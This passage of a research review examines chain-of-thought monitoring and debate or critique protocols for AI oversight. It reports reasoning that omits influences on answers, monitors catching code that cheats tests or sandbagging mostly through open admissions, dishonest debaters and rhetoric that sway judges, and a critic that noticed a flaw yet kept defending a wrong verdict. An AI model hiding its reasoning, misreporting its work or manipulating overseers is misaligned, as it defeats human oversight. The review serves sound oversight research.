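A model's reasoning can leave out influences on its answer even when the model can't solve the problem without writing out its reasoning. Bürger and colleagues studied hard prediction tasks, separating out correct answers that a model had less than a 1% chance of giving without reasoning. In a medical diagnosis task, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of these answers and another clinical attribute at least 24%, but the reasoning almost never acknowledged either influence. This shows that a model can need its reasoning for one part of a task and leave out an influence on another. For example, it may need to write out a conversion of laboratory units but take the patient's age into account without mentioning it. The result isn't evidence of hidden misbehaviour, because considering a patient's sex can be medically sound. Bürger and colleagues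 expect monitoring to work better when the behaviour itself requires long, dedicated reasoning.

Measured rates also depend on what counts as acknowledging a hint. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) compares three classifiers on the same 10,276 traces. Keyword patterns alone found an acknowledgement in 74.4% of the traces. A system that combined keyword patterns with three model judges found one in 82.6%, and Claude Sonnet 4, which had to decide whether the hint was a reason for the answer, found one in 69.7%. The last two rates are those given in *Lie to Me*.

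The disagreement was greatest for hints that quoted a professor, where the combined system counted 97.3% as acknowledged and Sonnet only 53.9%. The combined system accepted 883 of these traces that Sonnet rejected, and Sonnet accepted 2 that the combined system rejected. Most of the disagreement was therefore about traces that mentioned the professor without clearly relying on their opinion. The choice of classifier also affected the ranking of the 12 models, with Qwen3.5-27B first under the combined system and seventh under Sonnet. The 55.4% figure also comes from keywords, so a stricter test of reliance could change it considerably.

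### When reasoning can add to the output

*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* sets out conditions for reasoning to help a monitor. Let X be the prompt, Z the reasoning, O the output and Y the property of interest, such as whether the code cheats on its tests. The uplift δ is the gain in an ideal monitor's accuracy when it reads the prompt and the reasoning instead of the prompt alone. The paper proves that:

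**0 ≤ δ ≤ √(2 · I(Y; Z | X))**

I(Y; Z | X) is the mutual information between the property and the reasoning, given the prompt. Unlike V-information, it assumes a reader with unlimited ability. If it is zero, the reasoning can't help. If it is 0.02 in natural-logarithm units, the uplift is at most √(2 × 0.02) = 0.2, or 20 percentage points.

The reasoning must also share information with the output, but this isn't sufficient:

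**I(O; Z | X) = I(Y; Z | X) + I(O; Z | X, Y)**

The last term covers information about the output that is unrelated to the property. For instance, a trace might reveal that the code will be in Python and use a loop, without indicating whether it cheats. Reasoning can also share information with the output without having contributed to it, for example by containing excerpts from the output or justifying a decision the model had already made.

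This uplift is measured against the prompt, so it doesn't show whether the reasoning adds information beyond the output. For an ideal monitor that sees the prompt, reasoning and output, the reasoning helps only if it contains information about the property that the other two don't, which means I(Y; Z | X, O) is above zero. The paper assumes that the property depends only on the output and possibly the prompt, which makes this quantity zero. That assumption is reasonable for cheating code, because the cheat is in the code, but less reasonable for sandbagging, because a wrong answer doesn't show whether the model was trying.

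Real monitors can still benefit because they make mistakes. The paper distinguishes between failing to work out what the model will do from its reasoning and failing to recognise the property in the output, and predicts that the second kind of failure will be more common with current models. An admission helps with both because the monitor no longer has to find the cheat itself. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* recommends that developers report uplift as well as detection. Its audit found that none of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind disclosed all four of the indicators it proposes. Anyone reporting uplift should also state whether the comparison is with the prompt alone or with the prompt and the actions.

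### Two controls for admissions

Two simple controls would show how much of a monitor's score comes from admissions. One is a keyword baseline, which flags any trace that contains a word or phrase from a list. Researchers should choose the list using separate traces, then run the baseline on exactly the text the monitor sees. The other is to report results separately for traces with and without an open admission. Whoever labels the admissions shouldn't see the monitor's verdicts.

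The table shows an invented example with 100 traces of misbehaviour and 100 clean ones.

| | Traces | Flagged by monitor | Flagged by keywords |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Misbehaviour, openly admitted | 80 | 78 | 76 |
| Misbehaviour, not admitted | 20 | 4 | 1 |
| No misbehaviour | 100 | 10 | 8 |

The monitor catches 82% of the misbehaviour, only slightly more than the keyword list, which catches 77%. Their balanced accuracies are 0.860 and 0.845. When a trace contains no admission, the monitor catches only 20% of the misbehaviour, which is not much better than its 10% false alarm rate on clean traces.

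Separate results also help predict performance elsewhere. If only 30% of misbehaving traces contained an admission, and the monitor did as well on each kind as before, it would catch 0.30 × 97.5% + 0.70 × 20%, or about 43% of the misbehaviour, a drop that readers could not predict from a single detection rate of 82%.

The clean traces should include some in which the model discusses a cue and rejects it. *Investigating CoT Monitorability in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes a case in which GPT-4o mini, used as a monitor, flagged a model for misbehaviour even though the model had considered the planted cues, resisted them and answered correctly. A keyword baseline would often make the same mistake, so these traces test whether the monitor does better than keyword matching.

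Some studies have come close to running the keyword control. *When Reading the Chain of Thought Falls Short* tested methods based on word frequencies alongside language-model monitors on its nine tasks. Young's keyword patterns are similar to the proposed baseline. Their overall rate of 74.4% was close to Sonnet's 69.7%, but the two differed widely on individual models. The patterns found acknowledgements in 97.5% of Qwen3.5-27B's traces and 37.5% of Nemotron-Nano-9B's, while Sonnet found them in 68.3% and 60.9%. Every trace in that comparison came from a model that had followed a hint, so the comparison can't provide a false alarm rate. No study appears to have reported a monitor's detection rate separately for traces with and without an open admission.

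## Debate transcripts compared with the bare answers

Whether a debate can leak an answer depends on who chooses the answers. In most experiments, the researcher assigns the debaters opposite answers to a two-option question, and the judge sees both options from the start. Each option then has one debater endorsing it, so the endorsements alone don't help the judge choose. But if the debaters propose their own answers, each proposal is itself evidence about which answer is correct, and a judge can accept one without considering the speeches.

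The two designs therefore need different answer-only arms. When debaters are assigned sides, the judge can simply be asked the question with both options visible. If debaters choose their own answers, the judge has to see those answers without the speeches.

### How an assigned debater can give itself away

Debaters who are assigned their answers can still reveal which of them is defending the truth, most plainly by conceding. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) found that debaters often conceded when assigned the wrong answer. The researchers revised the prompts to discourage this, and paired each correct answer with the most tempting wrong one so that the dishonest debater had a plausible answer to defend.

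Length can also sway a judge. Khan and colleagues found that GPT-4-Turbo, one of their judges, favoured debaters who wrote longer arguments, even when the extra words added nothing. They therefore asked for about 100 words per argument and rejected any shorter than 70 or longer than 150.

A judge may be able to spot the wrong answer before the debate begins. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues had a model write false solutions to school mathematics problems and told it to remove stylistic oddities, such as extra information in brackets. They also told it to avoid impossible results, such as a negative height, because a weak judge could reject those without following the mathematics.

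A consultant who lies badly can also give away the answer. In the experiments of Michael and colleagues, human judges were right 87% of the time when GPT-4, acting as a consultant, defended the wrong answer, but only 74% of the time when it defended the right one. The researchers suggest that a clumsy lie gave the judges a strong signal, while an honest consultant never made them completely certain. Human consultants were better liars, and deceived the judges in 40% of the cases where they argued for the wrong answer.

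It isn't always clear whether a weak case for the false answer counts as a leak. Debate is supposed to work because falsehoods are harder to defend, so a judge who notices the weaker case is doing what the protocol intends. But the case may also be weak because models trained to be honest argue half-heartedly for things they believe are false. That signal would disappear with a model without that reluctance, and both Khan and colleagues and Kenton and colleagues list this as a limitation of their results.

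### Questions about a hidden text

The first experiments with human judges found no benefit from the arguments. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) paid professional writers to argue for a right or wrong answer to a question about a story of roughly 5,000 words. Each argument came with one to three short extracts from the story. Online workers then had 90 seconds to choose between the two answers, always with access to the story but with far too little time to read it.

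The workers saw the story alone, the story with the extracts, or the story with the extracts and the arguments. They were most accurate with the extracts but no arguments, and least accurate with the story alone. In a later survey, workers who said they had read the extracts were more accurate than those who hadn't. Reading the arguments made no significant difference to accuracy.

The writers had not seen each other's arguments, so the lack of rebuttal could have explained this result. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) tested this by adding a round of counter-arguments. The study also used better judges, the top half of a pilot group, and gave them up to five minutes per judgment. Without arguments, judges were right 74.8% of the time and wrong about 17% of the time, and they abstained on the rest. They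 were right 72.8% of the time after the first arguments and 72.2% after the counter-arguments. These differences weren't statistically significant, but they give no sign that rebuttal helped.

In later experiments, the judge could read only the passages of the story that the debaters chose to quote. Software marked the genuine quotations so that the judge could trust them.

| Debaters and judges | No speeches | Consultancy | Debate |
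|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Human debaters, human judges (Michael and colleagues) | not measured | 74% | 84% |
| GPT-4 debaters, human judges (Michael and colleagues) | not measured | 80% | 78% |
| GPT-4-Turbo debaters, model judge (Khan and colleagues) | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| GPT-4-Turbo debaters, human judges (Khan and colleagues) | 60% | 78% | 88% |

In Khan and colleagues' study, the judges who saw no speeches still saw the question and both answers, so they formed a proper answer-only arm. The human judges in that arm answered a separate set of 24 questions, which makes the human baseline less exact. Michael and colleagues had no such arm, but their judges' initial beliefs were so close to even that 50% is a reasonable substitute for a measured baseline.

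The debates of Khan and colleagues raised model judges' scores by 28 points, from 48% without the story to 75.6%. A judge that could read the whole story scored 92.5%, so debate closed about 62% of the gap between having no access to the story and having all of it. The judges could see both answers throughout, so restating them can't explain the gain. The judges must have got something useful from the transcripts, but it could have been the quotations, the reasoning around them or signs of which debater was honest.

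### Separating quotations from argument

Khan and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the quotations from that of the arguments by running debates with quotations only, with arguments only and with both. The GPT-4-Turbo judge was most accurate with quotations only and least accurate with arguments only, where a dishonest debater could invent a version of the story that the judge could not check. Adding arguments to the quotations made the judge less accurate because they helped the dishonest debater more than the honest one. Khan and colleagues kept the arguments in their main experiments because people find them more natural to read. Kenton and colleagues conclude from this test that the verified quotations, rather than the arguments, account for most of the benefit.

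The debate may still have been useful, because someone had to search a long story for the relevant lines, and each debater had a motive to find the ones that helped its side. Of the 16 human judges who answered a questionnaire, 81% said they relied mostly on the quotations. In 67% of the debates that human judges got wrong, the debater with the correct answer had chosen its quotations poorly. The experiments show that competing debaters can find useful evidence, but not that a judge benefits from their reasoning about it.

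The best evidence on the other side comes from Michael and colleagues. Their human consultants quoted more of the story per round than their human debaters (402 characters against 362), yet judges did worse with consultancy, so the amount of evidence can't explain debate's advantage. Michael and colleagues suggest that a debater's claim becomes more credible when an informed opponent fails to refute it. This is plausible, but a consultant's quotations all support one side, and half the time that side is wrong. Quotations from both sides could produce the same advantage without any argument.

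### When the judge sees everything the debaters see

A debate can easily help when the judge can't see a text that the debaters can. Kenton and colleagues therefore included tasks in mathematics, logic, science and general knowledge where the judge had the same material as the debaters. All nine of their tasks had two options, and the judge saw both when answering alone, so comparing its answers with and without a debate isolates what the speeches added.

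On the three tasks with a hidden article, every judge except the weakest, Gemma 7B, was more accurate with debate than when answering alone. Giving the judge the article worked better still. On the five text tasks without a hidden article, debate made GPT-3.5 more accurate (p = 0.037), made no significant difference to Gemini 1.0 Pro, and made Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro less accurate. However, Gemini 1.5 Pro was both judge and debater, so it had no stronger model to learn from. Debate made no significant difference on questions that combined text and images.

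The judge's ability may have limited these gains. Kenton and colleagues read 12 debates about synthetic logic problems that Gemini 1.5 Pro had judged wrongly, and found that the judge had made a logical error in 11 of them. The losing debater had often pointed out the flaw in its opponent's case, but the judge didn't make use of this point. Argument lift measures how much a particular judge can get from the speeches, so a lift of zero doesn't prove that the speeches contained no useful arguments.

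Kenton and colleagues also looked separately at cases where a debater was assigned the answer it would have chosen itself, which they called open debate. When the debater's preferred answer was wrong, judges were much more likely to reject it in a debate than in a consultancy, though they were also somewhat more likely to reject a right one. The judges read the same transcripts as in the assigned version and didn't know which side a debater preferred, so we can't tell from their verdicts how much they would have deferred to an answer they knew the stronger model had picked.

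### How much is left for rebuttal

Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, came closest to separating the effects of a debate's parts. They trained versions of Llama 3 8B to win debates or consultancies about hidden stories, and trained GPT-4-Turbo to judge them. They then measured the judge's accuracy in four setups, each adding something to the one before.

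| Arrangement | Accuracy | What it adds |
|---|---:|---|
| Single consultancy | 68% | One consultant defends an assigned answer, which is wrong half the time |
| Ensembled consultancy | 72% | The judge rates a consultant for each side separately, and the researchers average the ratings |
| Double consultancy | 75% | The judge reads both consultants' speeches together |
| Debate | 77% | The speakers can respond to each other |

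The first four points come from covering both sides. Averaging helps partly because it cancels out a judge's tendency to believe whoever is speaking, which requires no new arguments. Suppose a judge gives a consultant an 80% chance of being right when it is honest and 60% when it is lying. In single consultancy, the judge sides with the consultant in both cases and is right half the time. In the ensembled version, the true answer gets 80% from the honest consultancy and 40% from the dishonest one, so it averages 60% and the judge picks it.

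The next three points of judge accuracy come from reading the two cases side by side. The remaining two aren't purely due to rebuttal, because the debaters had trained against an opponent while the consultants had trained alone. When Arnesen and colleagues shortened the debates to a single round, in which neither side could respond to the other, the judge was just as accurate. Either the debaters' rebuttals were poor or the judge made no use of them.

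An opponent may still be valuable during training. The judge's accuracy rose by 4 points as the debaters trained, while training consultants produced no clear improvement. Over the course of training, the debaters came to quote 96% more words from the story, and the consultants 70% fewer. The debaters' success with the trained judge had a correlation of 0.98 with their success with an untrained GPT-4o, compared with 0.51 for the consultants, who had apparently learned tricks that worked on one judge. An opponent discourages such tricks because an empty speech looks worse next to one full of evidence.

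### When debaters propose their own answers

In February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako reported an experiment in which the debaters wrote their own answers, so both could be right or both wrong. They used programming problems from BigCodeBench+, where automatic tests decide whether a solution works, and abstract visual puzzles from ARC-AGI. GPT-5-mini debated with the weaker GPT-5-nano as judge, and Qwen3-8B debated with Qwen3-4B as judge. The judge could approve both answers or neither.

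The experiment compared seven formats. In six of them, the judge saw either one proposed answer or two from different participants, along with a debate, a consultancy in which the participants never responded to each other, or no speeches at all. The debate over a single answer included a critic. In the seventh, the judge solved the problem alone.

Removing the speeches left the judge's accuracy unchanged or improved it in nearly every condition. On the programming problems, judges who saw only the answers were significantly more accurate than judges who saw either kind of debate. On ARC-AGI, they were as accurate as judges who saw the best-performing format with speeches. Elasky and Nakasako conclude that the whole advantage over a judge working alone came from seeing the stronger model's answers. In the earlier decomposition, the argument lift was zero or negative. The size of the answer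 lift is less certain because solving a problem and grading a solution are different tasks.

The worst results came from the GPT-5 models on programming problems with two proposed answers.

| | Answers only | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| False acceptance rate | 30% | 39% | 90% |
| Right verdicts when both answers were wrong | not reported | 62% | 11% |

Overall accuracy can hide a failure like this. Both GPT-5 answers were correct in 82% of the programming rounds, so a judge who approved everything would have been right in at least that many. The failure occurred mainly in the few rounds where both answers were wrong, when an overseer is most needed.

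Elasky and Nakasako also compared verdicts on the same questions with and without speeches. Two-sided consultancy changed 4.6% of the verdicts, while debate changed 21%. Of the changes after debate, 76% made the judge less accurate. Even if all the others were improvements, accuracy would still fall by about 11 percentage points (0.21 × (0.76 − 0.24)).

They suggest that a judge who watches two confident participants answer each other's objections concludes that one of them must be right. In their preliminary data, the judges also seemed to generally favour calling both answers correct. This tendency is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since the same judges were far more sceptical of participants in consultancy, who didn't interact.

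Elasky and Nakasako got a more encouraging result when they had the participants write four versions of each speech and use the highest-scoring one, a method called best-of-four. The proposed answers stayed the same, so any change in accuracy had to come from the speeches. The table shows the results for GPT-5 models on ARC-AGI puzzles with one proposed answer.

| | One version | Best of four |
|---|---:|---:|
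| Consultancy | 78.0% | 75.0% |
| Debate | 72.6% | 80.1% |

On ARC-AGI, selection helped debate by 7.5 points and hurt consultancy by 3, a relative gain of 10.5 points for debate. Debate's false acceptance rate fell by 14.7 points. The Qwen models showed a similar relative gain of 8.8 points on the same task. On programming problems with one proposed answer, however, selection favoured consultancy by about 2 points for both model families. Debate won only one of its 16 comparisons with consultancy, this ARC-AGI result, and it lost 11 and tied 4.

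The ARC-AGI result shows that better speeches can lead to better verdicts, and it is the study's best reason to think that training debaters might help. It doesn't show that judges did better with the selected speeches than they would have with none, because the comparison was with consultancy, and judges who saw only the answers had matched the best format on these puzzles. Elasky and colleagues got results more favourable to debate in a later study with one proposer and a critic.

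The arguments also helped reveal flaws in the benchmark, a benefit that the judge's accuracy doesn't measure. When two models disagreed about whether a program was correct, the cause was often an ambiguous specification or a faulty test. This prompted Elasky and Nakasako to clean up the original benchmark. Of its 1,140 tasks, they found 171 with broken tests and 208 with ambiguous specifications. Judges were 20 to 25 points more accurate on the cleaned version.

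### Measuring whether a protocol favours the truth

The agent score difference of Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues measures how much an agent gains by arguing for the truth:

**Agent score difference = log p(true) − log p(false)**

Here p(true) and p(false) are the probabilities that the judge gives the agent's answer when that answer is true and when it is false. The two come from separate runs, so they don't have to add up to 1. But in a debate between two copies of one model that speak at the same time, the judge reads the same transcript whichever copy counts as the agent, so the two probabilities do add up to 1. If the judge gives the true answer 0.8, the false one gets 0.2, and the difference between their log probabilities is log(0.8 / 0.2) = 1.39.

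A judge who hears no speeches can also be scored, because an agent rewarded by that judge would argue for whatever the judge already believed. Debate can therefore be compared directly with the answer-only arm. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues made this comparison on 100 school mathematics problems, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. To avoid taking the logarithm of zero, they used a version of the score based on squared errors, which by their formula simplifies to 2 × [p(true) − p(false)].

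| Protocol | Score | p(true) − p(false) |
|---|---:|---:|
| No speeches | 1.235 | 0.62 |
| One argument for one side | 1.229 | 0.61 |
| Consultancy, with questions from the judge | 0.283 to 0.367 | 0.14 to 0.18 |
| Debate | 1.366 to 1.423 | 0.68 to 0.71 |

The last column is like Youden's J, but uses probabilities instead of acceptances. Debate is only slightly better than showing the judge the two answers without speeches, although it looks about four times as good as consultancy. With the answers alone, the judge gave the correct one an average probability of about 81%, and debate raised this to between 84% and 86%. Some debaters had a calculator that the judge lacked, so even this gain may partly reflect extra information.

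The very low scores also show how misleading consultancy is as a baseline. Hearing a single argument barely changed the incentive to be honest, but letting the judge question the consultant greatly weakened it. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues think the conversation gave the consultant more opportunity to manipulate the judge.

The agent score difference measures how strongly a protocol favours the truth, but not why. A protocol would score well if dishonest agents conceded, wrote oddly or argued without conviction. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues acknowledge that the measure relies on current models being able to imitate a dishonest agent reasonably well.

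### Changing the rhetoric and keeping the evidence

A direct way to test for signalled leaks is to add the same cue to the honest side in some debates and to the dishonest side in others. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) did this in October 2026 with 369 human judges. Each judge read one debate about a detective story without having read the story. In each debate, one model accused the real culprit and another accused an innocent suspect.

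The researchers rewrote one side's speeches to exploit one of four weaknesses in judges: relying too much on early information, overlooking logical fallacies, trusting technical language or preferring longer arguments. Across all four, the changes moved verdicts towards the rewritten side by 8.6 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 2.9 to 14.2. Estimates for the individual techniques ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant.

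This shows that letting an opponent reply doesn't fully protect human judges from rhetoric. The size of the effect is harder to generalise, because Liu and colleagues kept a rewritten debate only if it swayed at least one of six model judges in the intended direction and none in the opposite direction, so participants never saw the weaker rewrites. The longer speeches also contained an extra supporting reason, which a sensible judge might count as evidence.

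Judges were right 63% of the time when the honest side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to speaking order. However, the honest side always spoke first in the same two stories and second in the other two, so the second pair of stories may have been harder. If the two groups were about the same size, overall accuracy was around 52%, hardly better than a coin toss. The study didn't include judges who saw no debate, so it can't show whether the speeches helped.

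Participants who recognised the rhetoric were less often swayed by it. The 88 who correctly identified the rewritten side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Among participants who explained their verdicts, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. More careful readers may simply have been better at both spotting the rhetoric and judging the case, but the pattern resembles the story experiments, where quotations helped judges more than arguments did.

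### Which studies had an answer-only arm

The table starts with the studies that tested judges on the answers without speeches.

| Study | Answer-only arm | What the comparison showed |
|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one round | Yes, with and without extracts | Extracts helped, but arguments did not |
| Parrish and colleagues, two rounds | Yes, with extracts | No significant effect of arguments or counter-arguments |
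| Khan and colleagues | Yes | A gain of 28 points with a hidden story, though quotations did better without the arguments |
| Kenton and colleagues | Yes | Gains with a hidden article for most judges, mixed results otherwise |
| Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues | Yes | A small gain on mathematics problems |
| Elasky and Nakasako | Yes, with self-chosen answers | No gain on puzzles and a loss on programming problems |
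| Michael and colleagues | No | Debate beat consultancy with human debaters, but not with GPT-4 |
| Arnesen and colleagues | No | Debate beat consultancy, with little sign that rebuttal helped |
| Liu and colleagues | No | Rhetoric moved verdicts towards whichever side used it |

The studies that didn't test the judge with the answers alone can compare one debate protocol with another, but they can't show that the speeches helped. In the studies that did, the only large gains came from tasks where the debaters could quote a text that the judge couldn't read. When the judge could see the whole problem, the speeches helped a little at best, and in the experiment where debaters chose their own answers, the speeches sometimes made the judge much worse at noticing that all the debaters were wrong.

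## Critiques: the critic's verdict and the critic's reasons

A critic reviewing a program might write, "This is wrong. If the list is empty, line 4 divides by zero." The comment contains a verdict and a reason, which a judge can check by looking at line 4. A judge who trusts the critic can reject the program because of the verdict without checking the reason.

Both judges reject the program, so comparing verdicts with and without the critique won't show which part of it helped. That takes a verdict-only condition, in which the judge sees the answer and learns only whether the critic agrees with it. The gain from a critique then splits in the same way as the gain from a justification:

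**Gain from the critique = gain from the verdict + gain from the reasons**

Suppose a judge scores 0.65 when it sees only the answer and 0.85 when it also sees the full critique. If adding just the critic's verdict raises the score to 0.84, the reasons add almost nothing, and a developer could drop the judge and use the verdict directly. The critic's mistakes would then go straight into the reward. If adding just the verdict raises the score only to 0.70, most of the gain comes from the reasons, and the judge may be able to catch some of the critic's mistakes.

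### A large gain on problems the judge could see

Elasky and colleagues tested critics on 976 competitive programming problems and 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, in which the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new one. The proposer and the critic were copies of one model, and a weaker model judged whether the proposed answer was correct. The judge saw the answer alone, the answer with the proposer's defence (open consultancy), the answer with the critic's opening message, or a full debate. In nearly all comparisons, it ruled on the same proposed answers in every condition.

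| Debater and judge | Task | Debate compared with consultancy | Critic's opening compared with answer alone | Change in right answers accepted | Change in wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | +18.5 | +1.8 | −35.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | +17.7 | +12.3 | −20.5 |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | +14.0 | +33.3 | +8.5 |
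| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | −1.6 | +0.9 | +4.5 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | +2.3 | +3.4 | −0.6 |

Both comparisons are in macro-F1 points. The last two columns show how the critic's opening changed the percentages of right and wrong answers that the judge accepted. In the three successful pairings, those changes raise balanced accuracy by about 18, 16 and 12 points, so the critic did more than make the judge stricter or more lenient. For the other two pairings, the data rule out a debate gain of more than about 3 to 5 points.

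These gains are much larger than those from the debates in the previous section where the judge could see the whole problem. Elasky and colleagues had earlier found that debate made judges accept far more wrong programs, a result they attribute to ambiguous specifications and faulty tests.

The critic's first message accounted for the gain. In the successful pairings, judges gave the same verdict with and without the later speeches on 94% to 99% of questions. Adding a second consultant instead of a critic, which gave judges more text in the proposer's favour, made no significant difference to the larger Qwen pairing and lowered the smaller one's score by 5.6 points.

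The size of the gain depends on how well the judge does without a critic. Elasky and colleagues had instructed code judges to distrust the proposer's defence and to build their own test of the program. When they removed these instructions, the larger Qwen pairing's gain over consultancy fell from 14.0 to 7.3 points, mostly because the judge's performance without a critic improved.

### The missing condition

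The study has no verdict-only condition. In an opening-only debate, the judge sees what the paper calls the critic's stance. In the full transcripts in the paper's appendix, the stance contains the critic's worked checks and conclusion for Qwen and Opus, but only the decision to disagree for gpt-oss.

If every opening-only debate with gpt-oss used that short form, those debates would amount to a verdict-only test. But the gpt-oss critic was less accurate than its judge, so neither its verdicts nor its reasons could be expected to help much. For the pairings where the critic did help, it is still unknown how much of the help came from its verdicts and how much from its reasons. Finding out would be cheap, since the whole set of opening-only debates for the larger Qwen pairing cost about $21.

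### Signs that judges copied the verdict

In the successful pairings, the judges who saw the critic came within 3 points of its macro-F1 score. The table shows the same pattern in error rates, calculated from the paper's counts of right and wrong verdicts.

| Debater and judge | Judge, answer alone | Judge, with critic's opening | Critic |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 22% | 11% | 11% |
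| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 24% | 9% | 9% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 37% | 20% | 22% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 17% | 18% | 20% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 25% | 23% | 24% |

A judge that copies the critic's verdict gains whenever the critic is the better classifier, by exactly the difference in their performance. Elasky and colleagues identify a similar condition for debate to help. However, a judge that checks the critic's reasons also needs a critic with information the judge lacks, so the condition is consistent with both copying and checking.

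Better evidence for copying comes from changing the judge. Elasky and colleagues reran only the judging on the larger Qwen pairing's transcripts, with two judges and two sets of instructions.

| Judge and instructions | Macro-F1, answer alone | Macro-F1, with critic's opening |
|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen3.5-35B, original | 0.661 | 0.846 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, simpler | 0.746 | 0.847 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, original | 0.801 | 0.847 |
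| Qwen3.5-122B, simpler | 0.788 | 0.846 |

The judge's unaided score varied by 14 points, but its score with the critic barely changed. The critic's own score works out to about 0.86. Copying the critic's verdict would produce this stability, because the judge's score would then depend on the critic's accuracy rather than its own.

A judge that checked the critic's objections could also score close to the critic, since it would miss any flaws the critic had missed. But it should discard at least some false objections. This critic objected to right answers in 3.5% of all cases, and a judge that discarded all of those objections and found no other flaws would have scored about 0.90. The Qwen3.5-35B judge rejected right answers in 3.4% of cases, almost as often as the critic.

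Equal error rates don't prove that the judge and the critic made the same errors. The paper doesn't report how often a judge overruled the critic or how often it was right to do so. Elasky and colleagues are releasing the individual verdicts, so others could count both.

### Signs that judges checked the reasons

Elasky and colleagues had Claude Opus review the judges' written verdicts and label those in which the judge did its own work, such as tracing the program on an input or deriving the puzzle's rule. In the successful pairings, judges did their own work in 78% to 100% of the correct verdicts reviewed, across all conditions. The other two judges did so in 61% to 82% without a critic, but in only 16% to 53% with one. Elasky and colleagues conclude that the successful judges treated the critic's message as a claim to check, while the others accepted it as testimony.

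Even considerable measurement error would not eliminate the difference. On the code problems, each figure comes from 51 to 89 transcripts, and no person checked the labels. But the figures cover only correct verdicts, and a judge's written checking isn't always the basis for its verdict. The code judges had instructions to trace an example before ruling, so a judge could have done that and then followed the critic anyway.

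The amount of checking can't explain the gain either. Without a critic, the Qwen3.5-35B judge checked the answer itself in 94% of the correct verdicts reviewed, yet it misjudged 22% of all answers. If checking explains the improvement, the critic must have changed what the judge checked. That is plausible, since an unaided judge often just reran the examples in the problem statement.

A bare "disagree" might also have prompted the judge to search harder and find the flaw itself, so the verdict alone could produce the gain without the judge copying it. A verdict-only condition would therefore need a second measurement, such as whether the judge can name the flaw.

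### Two cases where the verdict and the reasons diverge

Elasky and colleagues illustrate checking with a problem about trees. Given two numbers, n and s, a program must build a rooted tree with n points whose subtree sizes add up to s, or report that none exists. A point's subtree consists of that point and everything below it. The total is smallest for a star, in which all the other points hang directly from the root. The root's subtree has size n and the other n − 1 subtrees each have size 1, so the total is 2n − 1.

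The proposed program rejected only totals below n, so for n = 3 and s = 3 it printed "Yes" and a star whose total is 5. When the judge saw only the program, it reran the sample inputs plus one trivial case and accepted it. After the debate, the judge tried n = 3 and s = 3, worked out the lower bound and rejected the program.

*When does debate help a weak judge?*, by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, credits the critic in its summary of the study with pointing out the lower bound and supplying a failing case. But in the full transcript, the critic's official verdict is that the program is correct. The critic's first speech opens with what looks like private reasoning left in by accident. In it, the critic derives 2n − 1, notices that the program would wrongly accept n = 2 and s = 2, and decides to keep defending its verdict because its instructions forbid changing sides.

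The judge ruled that both participants were wrong. If it had copied the critic's verdict, it would have accepted a faulty program. The judge may have taken the lower bound from the stray reasoning or worked it out itself. The puzzle that the paper presents as a success is similar. The critic noticed that the proposed grid contained a second copy of the input, but dropped the objection and agreed with the proposer. The judge made the same objection, pointed out that every example contained only one copy, and rejected the grid.

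In the case presented as a failure, the judge rejected the critic's verdict. A program had to find the smallest number of grid points that would seal off every point within distance n of the origin. It printed four times the smallest power of two that is at least n. The critic argued that the program gave the wrong output for n = 0, where the correct answer is 1. The judge replied that the program handled n = 0 separately and printed 1, and accepted the program.

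The program in the full transcript tests for n = 0 and prints 1, although Elasky and colleagues say that it has no such special case and that the judge invented it. Unless the transcript contains a misprint, the judge read the code correctly and the critic's reason was false. The critic's verdict was still right, because the program fails on other inputs, such as n = 4, where it prints 16 instead of 20. This judge would have done better to copy the verdict than to examine the reason.

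These cases show that judges don't always copy the critic, but the researchers picked them as illustrations, so they don't show how often judges depart from its verdict. A judge's own checking doesn't always help, either. In another transcript, the proposer and critic both correctly endorsed a program, but the judge overruled them, citing a nonexistent bug that a line of the code specifically prevents.

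### What earlier critique studies controlled for

Two earlier studies partly addressed this problem by testing whether people could identify a particular flaw, which a verdict alone can't help them do.

In 2022, Saunders and colleagues asked paid labelers to list the flaws in summaries of long passages. Some worked unassisted, and others also saw eight critiques written by a model. On model-written summaries, unassisted labelers found something to criticize 54% of the time and gave an average rating of 5.6 out of 7. Assisted labelers found something 78% of the time and gave an average rating of 4.9. Seeing eight criticisms might make any summary look worse, so the lower ratings aren't good evidence that the critiques were informative.

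For a better test, the researchers asked people to write misleading summaries and record the flaw they had planted. Labelers found the planted flaw 27% of the time without assistance and 45% with it. The summary writers judged 73% of the unassisted criticisms and 71% of the assisted ones valid, so the extra criticisms weren't mostly spurious.

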